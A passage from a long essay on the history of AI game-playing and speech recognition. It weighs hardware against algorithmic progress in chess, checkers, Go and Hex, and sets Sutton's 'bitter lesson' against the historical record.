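- The new program runs on its own hardware. How *much* computing does the old program need to catch up?

Pure improvement in method shows up in both matches. Adaptation to big computers shows up only in the second.

Using Hippke's data, Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He estimated that modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computing by far more than a thousandfold. That is between five and six doublings for software and at least ten for hardware. At the playing strength of 2015, software contributed more than hardware, because the older programs can't reach that strength with any reasonable amount of computing. Newer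 programs are therefore better at every computer speed, but much of their advantage appears only on fast computers. The SAT time-leap comparison showed the same pattern.

One reader objected that chess is a poor guide to other fields because its progress came from many small tricks and no great breakthrough. Christiano replied that machine learning has also progressed through a slow accumulation of little tricks.

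Neural networks are the clearest case of adaptation to modern hardware. Since 2020 Stockfish has scored positions with a small network, designed so that each move changes only a little of the calculation. Meloni tested Stockfish with and without the network at different search sizes. Below about 700 to 800 positions a move, the old hand-written formula did as well or slightly better. With very large searches, the network reached the same strength with a sixteenth of the positions. It also took about twice as long per position, so at equal thinking time it gained only 50 to 60 rating points. An old processor would probably lose more, because it lacks the instructions that let modern chips do many small sums at once.

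Bigger networks go further in the same direction. Meloni measured Leela Chess Zero, which copies the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero, at over 2200 when it evaluates only one position per move, which is master level with practically no search. But evaluating each position takes a lot of arithmetic. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would reach the same rating with half the computing.

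In 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, and Google announced a contest for chess programs that work well without powerful computers. According to the forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (Pope 2024), the rules limited entries to a 64-kilobyte program, 5 megabytes of memory and one processor core. In the thread, the programmer H. G. Muller predicted that only alpha–beta with a hand-written evaluation would stand a chance, and suspected that the old Stockfish could be made to fit the limits. He made this forecast before the contest, so it is weak evidence about what small networks can do. But a modern program that fits in 5 megabytes needs at most about four times the memory of the largest PDP-10.

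New chess programs still play better than their predecessors on the same hardware. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 more. Both versions were released in 2026. The developers train Stockfish's neural networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has scored. Just reading those positions, at 1,000 instructions each, would take a 1 MIPS machine over three years.

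### An estimate for the 1970s

No one appears to have run a modern program on a 1970s mainframe, but the published curves allow a rough estimate of its speed. Stockfish 8 examined 1,000 positions a second on a 386 running at about 10 MIPS, so it used about 10,000 instructions per position. At that rate, it would examine 40 positions a second on the first PDP-10 and 250 on the KL-10. Chess 4.7 played Levy on a Control Data Cyber 176, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *CDC Cyber*. Accounts of its speed range from 2,600 to 3,600 positions a second, and a more elaborate program might have managed 1,000 on the same machine.

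The table gives two ratings for each machine because programs lose strength at different rates. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2012, weakens much faster than Stockfish 8 on small searches.

| Machine | Positions in three minutes | Rating by Houdini's curve | Rating by Stockfish's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10, first model | 7,200 | 1800 | 2150 |
| PDP-10, KL-10 model | 45,000 | 2400 | 2750 |
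| CDC Cyber 176 | 180,000 | 2700 | 3000 |

These are estimates, and the speeds could easily be wrong by a factor of three. That would shift the Cyber's rating by 100 to 200 points and the first PDP-10's by 400 or more. Memory would be a problem too. Modern programs record the 64 squares of the board in a single 64-bit word, but a PDP-10 needs two 36-bit words and a Cyber two 60-bit words, so somebody would have to rewrite the program to fit.

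But these figures are far above the ratings of the programs of the time. Mac Hack VI was rated about 1400 in 1967, and Chess 4.7 was above 2000 in 1978. McCarthy believed that existing computers could do far more with better programs, and he appears to have been right about chess. On the lower estimate, the KL-10 could have played as well as an International Master in 1976, when he wrote his reply to Moravec.

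### A check on a pocket calculator

*CE-Games Chess Engine* (February 2026) describes a chess program for the TI-84 Plus CE, a graphing calculator with an 8-bit processor running at 48 MHz. The program uses about 62 kilobytes of memory and examines about 370 positions a second. Its rating is about 2083 with 27 seconds a move (10,000 positions) and about 1355 with two seconds (740 positions). These ratings come from the project's own page and are based on matches against versions of Stockfish weakened to known ratings, a scale accurate to about 100 points.

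By Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 would be rated about 2300 with 10,000 positions, so the calculator program is weaker but close. Its results also confirm that strength rises steeply at low position counts, by nearly 200 points per doubling. The page also reports one of the few measurements of the gain from tuning. Adjusting the evaluation to fit a million positions from online games added 52 points, the largest single gain in the project.

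The same page puts the best commercial chess computers of the 1980s at 2000 to 2100, on hardware of about the same effective speed. This suggests a much smaller overhang than the Stockfish estimates do. But the old machines had about three minutes a move, and in that time the calculator could examine nearly seven times as many positions and might reach 2300 or 2400. Its programmer also finished the program in 16 days. Czub's *The future of computer chess* mentions a new program for older hardware, the TI-99/4A home computer of the early 1980s, written in the hope of beating the weak chess cartridge sold for it.

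Bernstein's program took eight minutes to examine about 2,400 positions on the IBM 704. With the same number of positions, the calculator program would have a rating of about 1700, far above Mac Hack VI. It would have fitted in the largest 704's memory, but it needs 13,500 to 40,000 instructions per position, based on the page's estimate that the calculator runs at 5 to 15 MIPS, while Bernstein's program needed about 8,000. A 704 would therefore have taken roughly 15 to 40 minutes a move to run it, or perhaps less, because the 704 handled 36 bits at a time and the calculator mostly handles eight.

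## Why was more computing power enough for checkers and not for Go?

The IBM 704 that ran Bernstein's chess program also ran Arthur Samuel's checkers program. By 1996 a program built on much the same plan was the strongest checkers player in the world, and in 2007 its developers proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Go programmers followed the same plan on increasingly fast computers, but in the early 2000s their programs still played like weak amateurs. Faster computers began to help in Go only after researchers found a different way to judge a position.

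### Samuel's program

The program that Samuel (1959) described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* looked at least three plies ahead and scored the final positions by adding up weighted features, such as piece advantage and mobility. It looked further if a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20 plies set by memory. The 32 playing squares fit into one of the IBM 704's 36-bit words, so four instructions could find every piece able to move in a given direction. Computing the board after a move took 1.5 milliseconds, and scoring it on 16 features took another 7.5. Samuel usually allowed about 30 seconds a move, enough to score about 3,000 positions.

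Samuel was mainly interested in programs that improve themselves, so he refused to give this one standard openings or other expert advice. In the first of the two learning methods he tried, the program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, with their scores. If a three-ply search ended at a saved position whose score had itself come from a three-ply search, the program was in effect looking six plies ahead. The tape grew to 53,000 positions, which took up about 200,000 words. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions, or 4 million words, and that the 704 could handle about a million, so this method did need a bigger computer.

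The second method used very little memory. The program played against a copy of itself and, after each move, compared the score it first gave a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the first score was too low, the program put more weight on the features that counted in the position's favour. It occasionally swapped its least useful feature for another from a list of 38. When the program won, the copy took on its weights. After 28 games, its play was approaching that of what people called "a better-than-average player".

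Samuel also considered a more general approach, a large network of simple units that would learn from reward and punishment without being given a list of features. He set it aside because the networks that anyone could build or simulate in 1959 were far too small. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm, and Samuel thought these networks fell short of even that.

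Samuel's checkers program was much weaker than its reputation. After it won a game against a capable player in the early 1960s, people were soon claiming that computers had "solved" checkers. But in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, according to *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967). The program's one draw was in a hurried game played in person.

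Figures in the 1967 paper also help explain why checkers suited faster computers. A player has only about six legal moves on average, because captures are compulsory and often leave only one. Alpha–beta pruning cut the number searched to about four, and sorting the moves with a short preliminary search cut it to 2.6. At 2.6 moves a ply, a computer a thousand times faster searches about seven plies deeper, nearly twice the gain in chess.

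By then Samuel had replaced the simple sum of features with tables that scored combinations of features. The program filled in these tables by studying masters' games. After about 174,000 positions, it ranked the master's move first 38% of the time without looking ahead. But people still had to write the features, and a program that could invent its own seemed to Samuel as far off as it had in 1959.

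### Chinook

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started work on Chinook in 1989. Much of its design was already in Samuel's program, including alpha–beta search, a weighted sum of features, and a store of positions to consult at the end of a line of play. But Chinook's programmers set the weights by hand, dropping the learning that had interested Samuel most, and they stored exact results where he had stored estimates.

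*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains how to get exact results by working backwards. With one piece on the board, the side that has it wins. For each of the 6,972 positions with two pieces, the program follows the moves until it reaches a one-piece position, whose result it knows, or a repetition, which is a draw. It then uses the two-piece results to solve positions with three pieces, and continues adding one piece at a time. There are 406 billion positions with eight pieces and 35 trillion with ten. The finished tables cover all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

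Compulsory captures clear the board quickly, so a search from the middle of the game soon reaches positions in the endgame tables. The program then no longer needs its evaluation function, because the tables give the result.

In 1992 Chinook played a match for the world title against Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch he withdrew because of illness after six draws, and he died eight months later. Schaeffer and colleagues judged that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but it never beat Tinsley in a completed match. That was one reason to want a proof, since a program that played perfectly could not lose to anyone.

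### Proving that checkers is a draw

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The proof needed two searches, one working backwards to build the tables and one working forwards from the start of the game. In the forward search, a managing program stored the unfinished proof and picked the positions that would advance it most. Other computers, about 50 on average in the final year, analysed these positions. Each position first got about 15 seconds of Chinook's alpha–beta search, 17 to 23 plies deep. If that did not settle the position, it got 100 seconds of a search designed for proofs.

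The stored proof has about 10 million positions, and each represents a search of roughly 10 million more. The forward search therefore covered about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game. So few are enough because, as with alpha–beta, proving that a player can at least draw requires finding only one good move on each of that player's turns. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that alpha–beta without the tables would have had to search about 10^21 positions, even on unreasonably optimistic assumptions. The tables and the better order of search thus reduced the work by a factor of about ten million.

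Faster computers were still essential. The eight-piece tables took from 1989 to 1996, and then the project stopped. IEEE Spectrum reports that Schaeffer thought computers lacked the processing power and memory to go further. When the group resumed in 2001, the same tables took a month to recompute. At Samuel's 1967 rate of 220 positions a second (66,000 in five minutes), the forward search alone would have taken 14,000 years.

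The proof used very little knowledge of checkers. The programmers started it from one line of best play in the human literature, which saved time but wasn't essential. Chinook's estimates helped determine which positions to examine next, so a bad estimate could waste effort but couldn't make the result wrong.

### What Go lacked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. A typical position has about 250 legal moves.

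| Game | Moves to choose from | Effective choices with alpha–beta | Extra plies from a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 6 | 2.6 (measured by Samuel) | 7.2 |
| Chess | 35 | 5.9 (perfect ordering) | 3.9 |
| Go, 19 × 19 | 250 | 15.8 (perfect ordering) | 2.5 |

The number of moves only partly explains why more computing power was not enough for Go. With perfect move ordering, an eight-ply search in Go has 7.8 billion end positions, which a machine as fast as Deep Blue could examine in about a minute. On a 9 × 9 board, Go has about as many legal moves per turn as chess and fewer possible positions. Chess methods failed there too, as Rémi Coulom (2006) pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

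The bigger obstacle was scoring a position without playing on. In checkers and chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, the number of stones on the board means little, because a large group may be doomed and a few well-placed stones may control a quarter of the board. Chess programs also search until they reach a quiet position before scoring it, and Go positions are rarely quiet. Go endgames don't shrink to a handful of pieces that a program can look up, because the board fills during play.

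Programmers therefore built as much Go knowledge into their programs as they could. The programs matched patterns, ran small searches to see whether a group could escape, and estimated each stone's influence on the area around it. One of the best, David Fotland's Many Faces of Go, was rated 12 kyu in 1993 based on hundreds of games on the Internet. Kyu numbers fall as players improve, and strong players move on to dan ranks. A beginner is 30 to 35 kyu after a few games, so 12 kyu is the level of a casual club player. These programs split the board into local problems, so they were weak at judging the whole position.

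### Playing at random

Bernd Brügmann, a physicist in Munich, described a method in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) that he admitted might sound ridiculous. His program, Gobble, played random games to the end, where scoring only takes counting. Each side kept a list of its possible moves, ordered by the average result of the earlier games in which it had played them. It followed the list, with random swaps that became rarer as the number of games grew. After a few hundred games, Gobble played the move at the top of its list.

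Beyond the rules, the program's only Go knowledge was not to fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. It played at about 25 kyu on a 9 × 9 board, better than a human beginner. Against Many Faces of Go it needed a head start of two or three stones, a very large advantage on such a small board. But it rated the centre as a better place to start than the edge without being programmed to.

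Gobble's main weakness was that it gave a move the same value whatever the opponent had just played. Brügmann knew this, and pointed out that a program could record how well each move worked as a reply to particular moves. Taken far enough, this would amount to a full search of the tree. But it would have needed many more games, and he could run only a few hundred per move, so he put the idea off.

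### Monte Carlo tree search

Random games are an inefficient way to compare moves if each move gets an equal share. Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, puts the cost of estimating a move's winning rate to within one percentage point at about 10,000 games. For all 81 opening moves on a 9 × 9 board, that is 810,000 games, most of them spent on bad moves. Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom developed for his program Crazy Stone, uses the early results to decide where the later games go. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

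1. Start at the current position and move down a stored tree, choosing a move at each position by a formula that favours moves with good results and moves with few tries.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Play a random game from there to the end. This is called a playout.
4. Update the number of games and wins for every position passed on the way down.

In the usual version, the program chooses the move with the largest value of

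W/N + c√(ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried the move, W is the number of those games it won, t is the total number of games through the position, and c sets how much it explores. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári took the formula from the problem of a gambler who has several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Suppose that 100 games have passed through a position, and c is √2.

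| Move | Games won | Win rate | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The program tries C next, although it has the worst record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C still wins only 40% after 40 games, its total drops to 0.89 and A again has the highest total. The tree therefore grows deepest along the good moves. Unlike Shannon's type B programs, this search never discards a move permanently.

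Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proved that when random games are combined with a search tree, the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of games grows. On artificial game trees, their method needed about as many tries as alpha–beta to find the right move, and could need fewer if a small error rate was acceptable. When random games were used without a tree, the error rate levelled off at a substantial level, so more computing could not have eliminated the errors.

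Coulom used his own formulas in Crazy Stone, which won a small online tournament in 2006. He thought luck had probably helped, so he also ran 100-game matches on a 9 × 9 board against GNU Go, a free knowledge-based program. Crazy Stone's win rate rose from 25% with four minutes a game to 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. It won those games by evaluating the whole board better. Coulom doubted that searching the whole 19 × 19 board this way was reasonable.

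He was too pessimistic. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* describes MoGo, the first Go program to use Kocsis and Szepesvári's formula. Its playouts were less random than Crazy Stone's, because after each move the program checked the eight neighbouring points for small patterns that call for a local reply. Gelly, Wang and colleagues report in *MoGo* that, at 70,000 playouts a move, the program beat GNU Go 47% of the time with uniformly random playouts and 81% of the time with the better playouts it had by November 2006. Better playouts alone added about 270 Elo points, so a little hand-written knowledge still mattered. By 2009 programs of this kind had reached professional level on 9 × 9 boards and strong amateur level on 19 × 19.

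### Could it have worked in 1990?

Nobody seems to have run a 2006-style tree search on a 1990 computer, so the table gives an estimate. Brügmann reported that several hundred 9 × 9 games took about a minute on a 16 MHz PC and a few seconds on an IBM workstation of a type first sold in 1990. Coulom reported 17,000 games a second on a PC of the mid-2000s. The table uses 500 for "several hundred", four for "a few seconds", and an assumed 35 moves a side.

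| Computer | Playouts per second | Thinking time per move | Playouts per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MHz PC | 8 | 100 seconds | 800 |
| IBM workstation | 125 | 100 seconds | 12,500 |
| Coulom's PC (4-minute games) | 17,000 | 7 seconds | 120,000 |

MoGo won 81% of its games against GNU Go with 70,000 playouts, presumably on a 9 × 9 board, which is a lead of about 250 Elo points. The workstation has time for 2.5 fewer doublings, and MoGo's patterns might also halve the number of playouts, which would remove one more. Coulom's matches suggest that a doubling was worth 30 to 60 points, but it is probably worth more in small searches, so suppose 60 to 100. The workstation would then be between 100 points behind GNU Go and 40 ahead, and would win 36% to 56% of its games. GNU Go 3.6 came out well over a decade after 1990 and was probably stronger than any program available in 1990.

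On a 9 × 9 board, an expensive workstation running MoGo's method would probably have beaten the programs of 1990, but the ordinary PC, with 800 playouts, probably would not. Playouts on the full board are more than four times as long, so the workstation could run only about 2,800 per move. Divided among 250 candidate moves, that is 11 playouts each, which leaves each move's estimated winning rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The knowledge-based programs would almost certainly have won on the full board.

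Developing the method on the workstation would have been harder than running it. To tune how Crazy Stone averages its results, Coulom ran about 524,000 playouts on each of 1,500 positions, and he repeated this a few times. One round takes 13 hours at 17,000 playouts a second, but about 73 days at 125 a second.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Random playouts evaluate some positions badly. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* tested ten leading programs of 2012 and 2013 on positions such as seki, where neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. A few of the best programs handled most of these positions because their playouts did, but searching the whole board was a poor way to solve them.

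DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the first network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it through self-play. The version that beat the European champion in 2015 ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

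AlphaZero, from 2017, dropped the human games and the random playouts. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a single network that takes the board position, estimates its value and suggests promising moves. The program plays against itself using the network and tree search together, which is stronger than using the network alone. It then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. This resembles Samuel's second method, in which a quick score was adjusted to match a deeper one, and TD-Gammon used a related method for backgammon in the 1990s. But AlphaZero's features came from a network, an approach Samuel had set aside because the networks available to him were too small.

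DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and the Go training took 13 days. At the chips' peak speed of 92 trillion small-number operations a second, that is at most 5 × 10^23 operations, comparable to the training of GPT-3. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and in a 1,000-game match it won 155 games and lost six. It needed to search far less during a game because it had done so much computing beforehand.

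### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured that exchange in Hex, where two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules, its board can be any size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against each other. The training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

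On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search computation to play equally well. For example, if one program searches 450 positions a move, another with ten times the training needs to search only about 30. This trade-off holds until the program searches a single position and plays directly from the network. Training happens once, but the program searches on every move, so extra training saves more computation the more games the program plays.

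Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation spent on one could replace computation spent on the other at so even a rate. His eventual explanation was that search has to improve the program's play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

Jones also measured how the training computation needed for perfect play grows with board size. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board with black, white and empty cells by 3^17, about 129 million. The computation needed rose only about sevenfold with each increase in board size. Among programs well short of perfect play, one with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two games in three, and strength improved smoothly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* cites similar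 results for Connect Four and Pentago, but all three games are much smaller than Go.

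## Does the record support the "bitter lesson"?

AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone and outplayed programs that had drawn on human games and hand-written patterns. Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thought the whole history of AI had gone this way. General methods that make use of more computation win in the end, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, because computing keeps getting cheaper. He made four observations:

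1. AI researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers enjoy doing it.
3. In the long run progress stalls, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if their computing power would never grow. On a fixed machine, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much faster machines become available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes.

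### How Sutton differs from Moravec

Moravec said in 1976 that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but lacked the machines to run them. McCarthy answered that they could have proved it with one overnight run. That reply doesn't work against Sutton, who says only that computation became available and that somebody then found a way to use it. Sutton takes faster computers for granted and criticizes what researchers chose to work on before those computers arrived.

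The two men also had different uses for the computation in mind. Moravec assumed that a seeing machine would apply about a thousand fixed operations, such as edge detection, to each picture. Sutton listed edge detection among the methods that computer vision had discarded. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down, so people should build in only methods that let a program discover things for itself.

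Sutton's claim that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily" is much stronger for the two together than for search alone. With many choices at each step, even a millionfold speed-up makes a search only a few steps deeper. That was enough to beat people at chess, but it would do little for a 30-step proof. Learning helps by reducing the number of choices worth trying. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a program given ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

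### Two meanings of "general"

The General Problem Solver was general because one program could take on any problem that a person had described in the right form. Sutton uses "general" for methods that keep improving as computing grows, even if the finished program can do only one thing. The General Problem Solver hardly meets that standard, because a much faster computer would have taken it only a few steps further.

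AlphaZero is general in Sutton's sense. DeepMind used the same procedure for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point about AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. Sutton replied that the idea was completely general and that MuZero's designers hadn't been trying to make one agent for all the games.

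He also told Patel that people used to call search and learning "weak methods", and that these "have just totally won". Training a neural network by small corrections is indeed a form of hill climbing, which was on Newell's list of weak methods. But for Newell, a weak method was one a program resorted to when it lacked knowledge, whereas Sutton's methods use computation to acquire it.

### Harpy and Hearsay-II

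Sutton says that statistical methods beat methods based on human knowledge in a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s. The contest was a five-year programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started in 1971. A committee under Newell had set the goal that by 1976 a system should understand connected speech on one subject, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

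Two of the systems came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Raj Reddy led the work. In Hearsay-II, separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar posted their guesses to a shared store called a blackboard, and a scheduler chose the most promising guess to work on. The program could begin with a phrase in the middle of the sentence and extend it in both directions.

Harpy did most of this work before anyone spoke. A compiler combined its knowledge into one network:

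1. It turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish was a legal sentence, such as "please show me everything".
2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it.
3. It applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

The finished network had about 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compile on a KL-10. To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the route that best matched the recording. If there are 33 choices for each word, there are about 43 billion possible seven-word sentences, but Harpy didn't have to try them separately. When two routes reach the same point at the same moment, they can continue in the same ways, so Harpy kept only the better one. A sentence with 50 segments of sound therefore needs at most 50 × 15,000 = 750,000 comparisons.

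Harpy reduced this further with beam search. After each segment, it dropped every route whose score was too far behind the best one, which left about 3% of the network to match, or about 22,500 comparisons in this example. It therefore kept more routes when many had similar scores and fewer when one was clearly ahead. Like Shannon's type B chess programs, Harpy could discard the right answer, but it kept routes that scored close to the best until it had more evidence.

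| | Goal for 1976 | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Instructions per second of speech | 300 million | 28 million | 85 million |
| Test | | 184 sentences, five speakers | 22 sentences, one speaker |

Hearsay-II's 9% is two sentences out of 22, so the accuracy comparison is rough. Reddy (1977), in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports 16% for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences with the same grammar, and 26% with a harder grammar. He reports an error rate for single words of 3% for Harpy. Two other teams' systems misunderstood more than half of their test sentences.

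Harpy still strained the computers of the time. Recognizing a three-second sentence took 84 million instructions, or about 34 seconds on a KL-10, and the program used 256K words of memory, as much as the first PDP-10s could address.

Hearsay-II's designers gave three reasons for Harpy's better accuracy. Its search took so little computation that it could keep more alternatives under consideration, and it had better rules for the joins between words. Its tests also needed less computing, so its programmers could debug and tune it far more. The last reason supports Moravec's weaker claim that faster experiments help people find better methods, although Harpy's speed came from its design.

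### Did the statistical method win?

The 1976 speech recognition results don't support the bitter lesson. Harpy, the most successful system, was full of hand-coded knowledge about grammar and pronunciation, and it used a third of the computing that Hearsay-II did. Reddy called speech one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

The statistical system was Dragon, which James and Janet Baker developed at Carnegie Mellon in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Dragon treated speech as a hidden Markov model, in which a speaker passes through a series of states, such as the parts of a word, and the next state depends only on the current one. Each state produces sounds with certain probabilities, and a listener has to work out the most likely series of states from the sounds. Dragon searched every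 route through its network.

Dragon fits Sutton's account. Across a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, while Hearsay-I, an earlier program with separate knowledge modules, got 69% wrong. But Dragon ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre then studied which design choices had mattered in the two programs. According to the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), he kept Dragon's kind of network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

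*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), which Reddy and James Baker wrote with a colleague, groups Harpy with Dragon as a hidden Markov system. Reddy wrote in his 1977 paper that the systems after Dragon didn't use the Markov model, and Lowerre's abstract supports this. The older accounts are probably better evidence of how Harpy worked.

Hidden Markov models became the dominant approach over the following decades. In 1987 another Carnegie Mellon system, Sphinx, used them to recognise continuous speech from new speakers after training on recordings of many others. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* names statistical learning, supported by more data and computing, as the most important cause of progress. Harpy's beam search remained the most widely used way to search such networks for decades, but Harpy's hand-compiled network was harder to extend. Reddy expected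 its memory use to cause trouble with vocabularies above 10,000 words, though he thought better storage could solve that.

After 2010, neural networks began to replace the part of these systems that matched sounds to states. Researchers also went back to simpler measurements of the sound, because a network could learn more useful features than people had designed. Sutton was therefore right about the forty years after the contest, although he was mistaken about who won it.

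### Chess and Go

Sutton says most computer-chess researchers were dismayed that Deep Blue won by deep search. By 1997 the strongest programs had been searching every move for about twenty years, so Sutton's description fits McCarthy better than the programmers. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, called Deep Blue a hybrid because it combined deep search with expert knowledge of chess. For example, it gave a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn about half the value of a rook on an open file. Campbell and colleagues thought this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

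Sutton's claim that human knowledge of Go proved "irrelevant, or worse" is also too strong. Hand-written patterns made MoGo much stronger, and AlphaGo's training started with human games. AlphaZero later did without either, which supports his claim about the long run.

Nielsen objected that the bitter lesson doesn't help someone decide what to do now, since "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guessed that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built like AlphaZero. The amount of computation AlphaZero needed supports his guess. Its Go training took up to 5 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken a machine as fast as Deep Blue about 2,000 years. Chess needed less training than Go, but still far more than any laboratory could have done then.

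He also thought that Sutton had chosen favourable examples. In integer factorisation, he wrote, better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster hardware. Satisfiability solvers don't clearly support either side. Clause learning was a human idea, but it works on any problem in the right form, and faster machines helped the solvers that used it much more than they helped the older ones.

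### What people still build into neural networks

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week or so in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design each network's structure and training, collect the examples and write the labels, and he counted all of that as building knowledge in.

His main example was the convolutional network for recognising images. A layer with one unit for each pixel of a 256 × 256 picture would have 4.3 billion adjustable weights if every unit could respond to every pixel. A convolution with a 3 × 3 window has nine, and it uses the same nine at every position because a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle. A person supplied that assumption, and Brooks thought it would be wasteful to make the network learn it.

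Sutton had already granted this example, writing that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a good test for whether built-in knowledge is useful or harmful, which is whether it rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly passes this test. So do alpha–beta pruning and Gelernter's diagram, but the plausible-move rules of 1960s chess programs failed it. Faster computers make knowledge that passes the test more useful, and they expose the errors in knowledge that fails it.

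Nielsen reports that physicists have made a similar point. They found some problems in particle physics nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but workable once they built in the symmetries of the equations. He also quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thought the bitter lesson applied more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express in mathematics.

Brooks also warned that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and that slower improvement in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical. He was right about who could afford it, but he underestimated how far specialised chips and larger budgets would take the approach. Nielsen, by contrast, expected computing per dollar to improve a further millionfold over a few decades.

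### Stockfish's learned evaluator

In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept their alpha–beta search and added a small neural network to score positions. Yu Nasu had originally designed this kind of network for programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess.

Each input to the network stands for a combination of one king's square, another piece and that piece's square. There are about 41,000 such inputs for each king, but at most 30 apply at once, because there are at most 30 other pieces on the board. The first layer adds up a list of 256 numbers for each input that applies. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one, instead of adding up all 30 again. When a king moves, it has to recompute the sum. Updating the sum this way made a neural network fast enough to use on millions of positions a second.

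Learned evaluation proved better than Stockfish's hand-written formula, which the developers deleted in 2023. But the program's search still uses many hand-written chess rules to decide which moves to examine more deeply, and Stockfish has stayed at or near the top of the rankings against programs that follow AlphaZero more closely. Its network trains on positions scored by Leela, one of those programs, so Stockfish also benefits from the large-scale computation Sutton recommends.

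### Sutton on language models

Many people used Sutton's essay to justify training ever larger language models. Sutton was less sure, and told Patel it was an interesting question whether these models were a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", in the form of text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost out.

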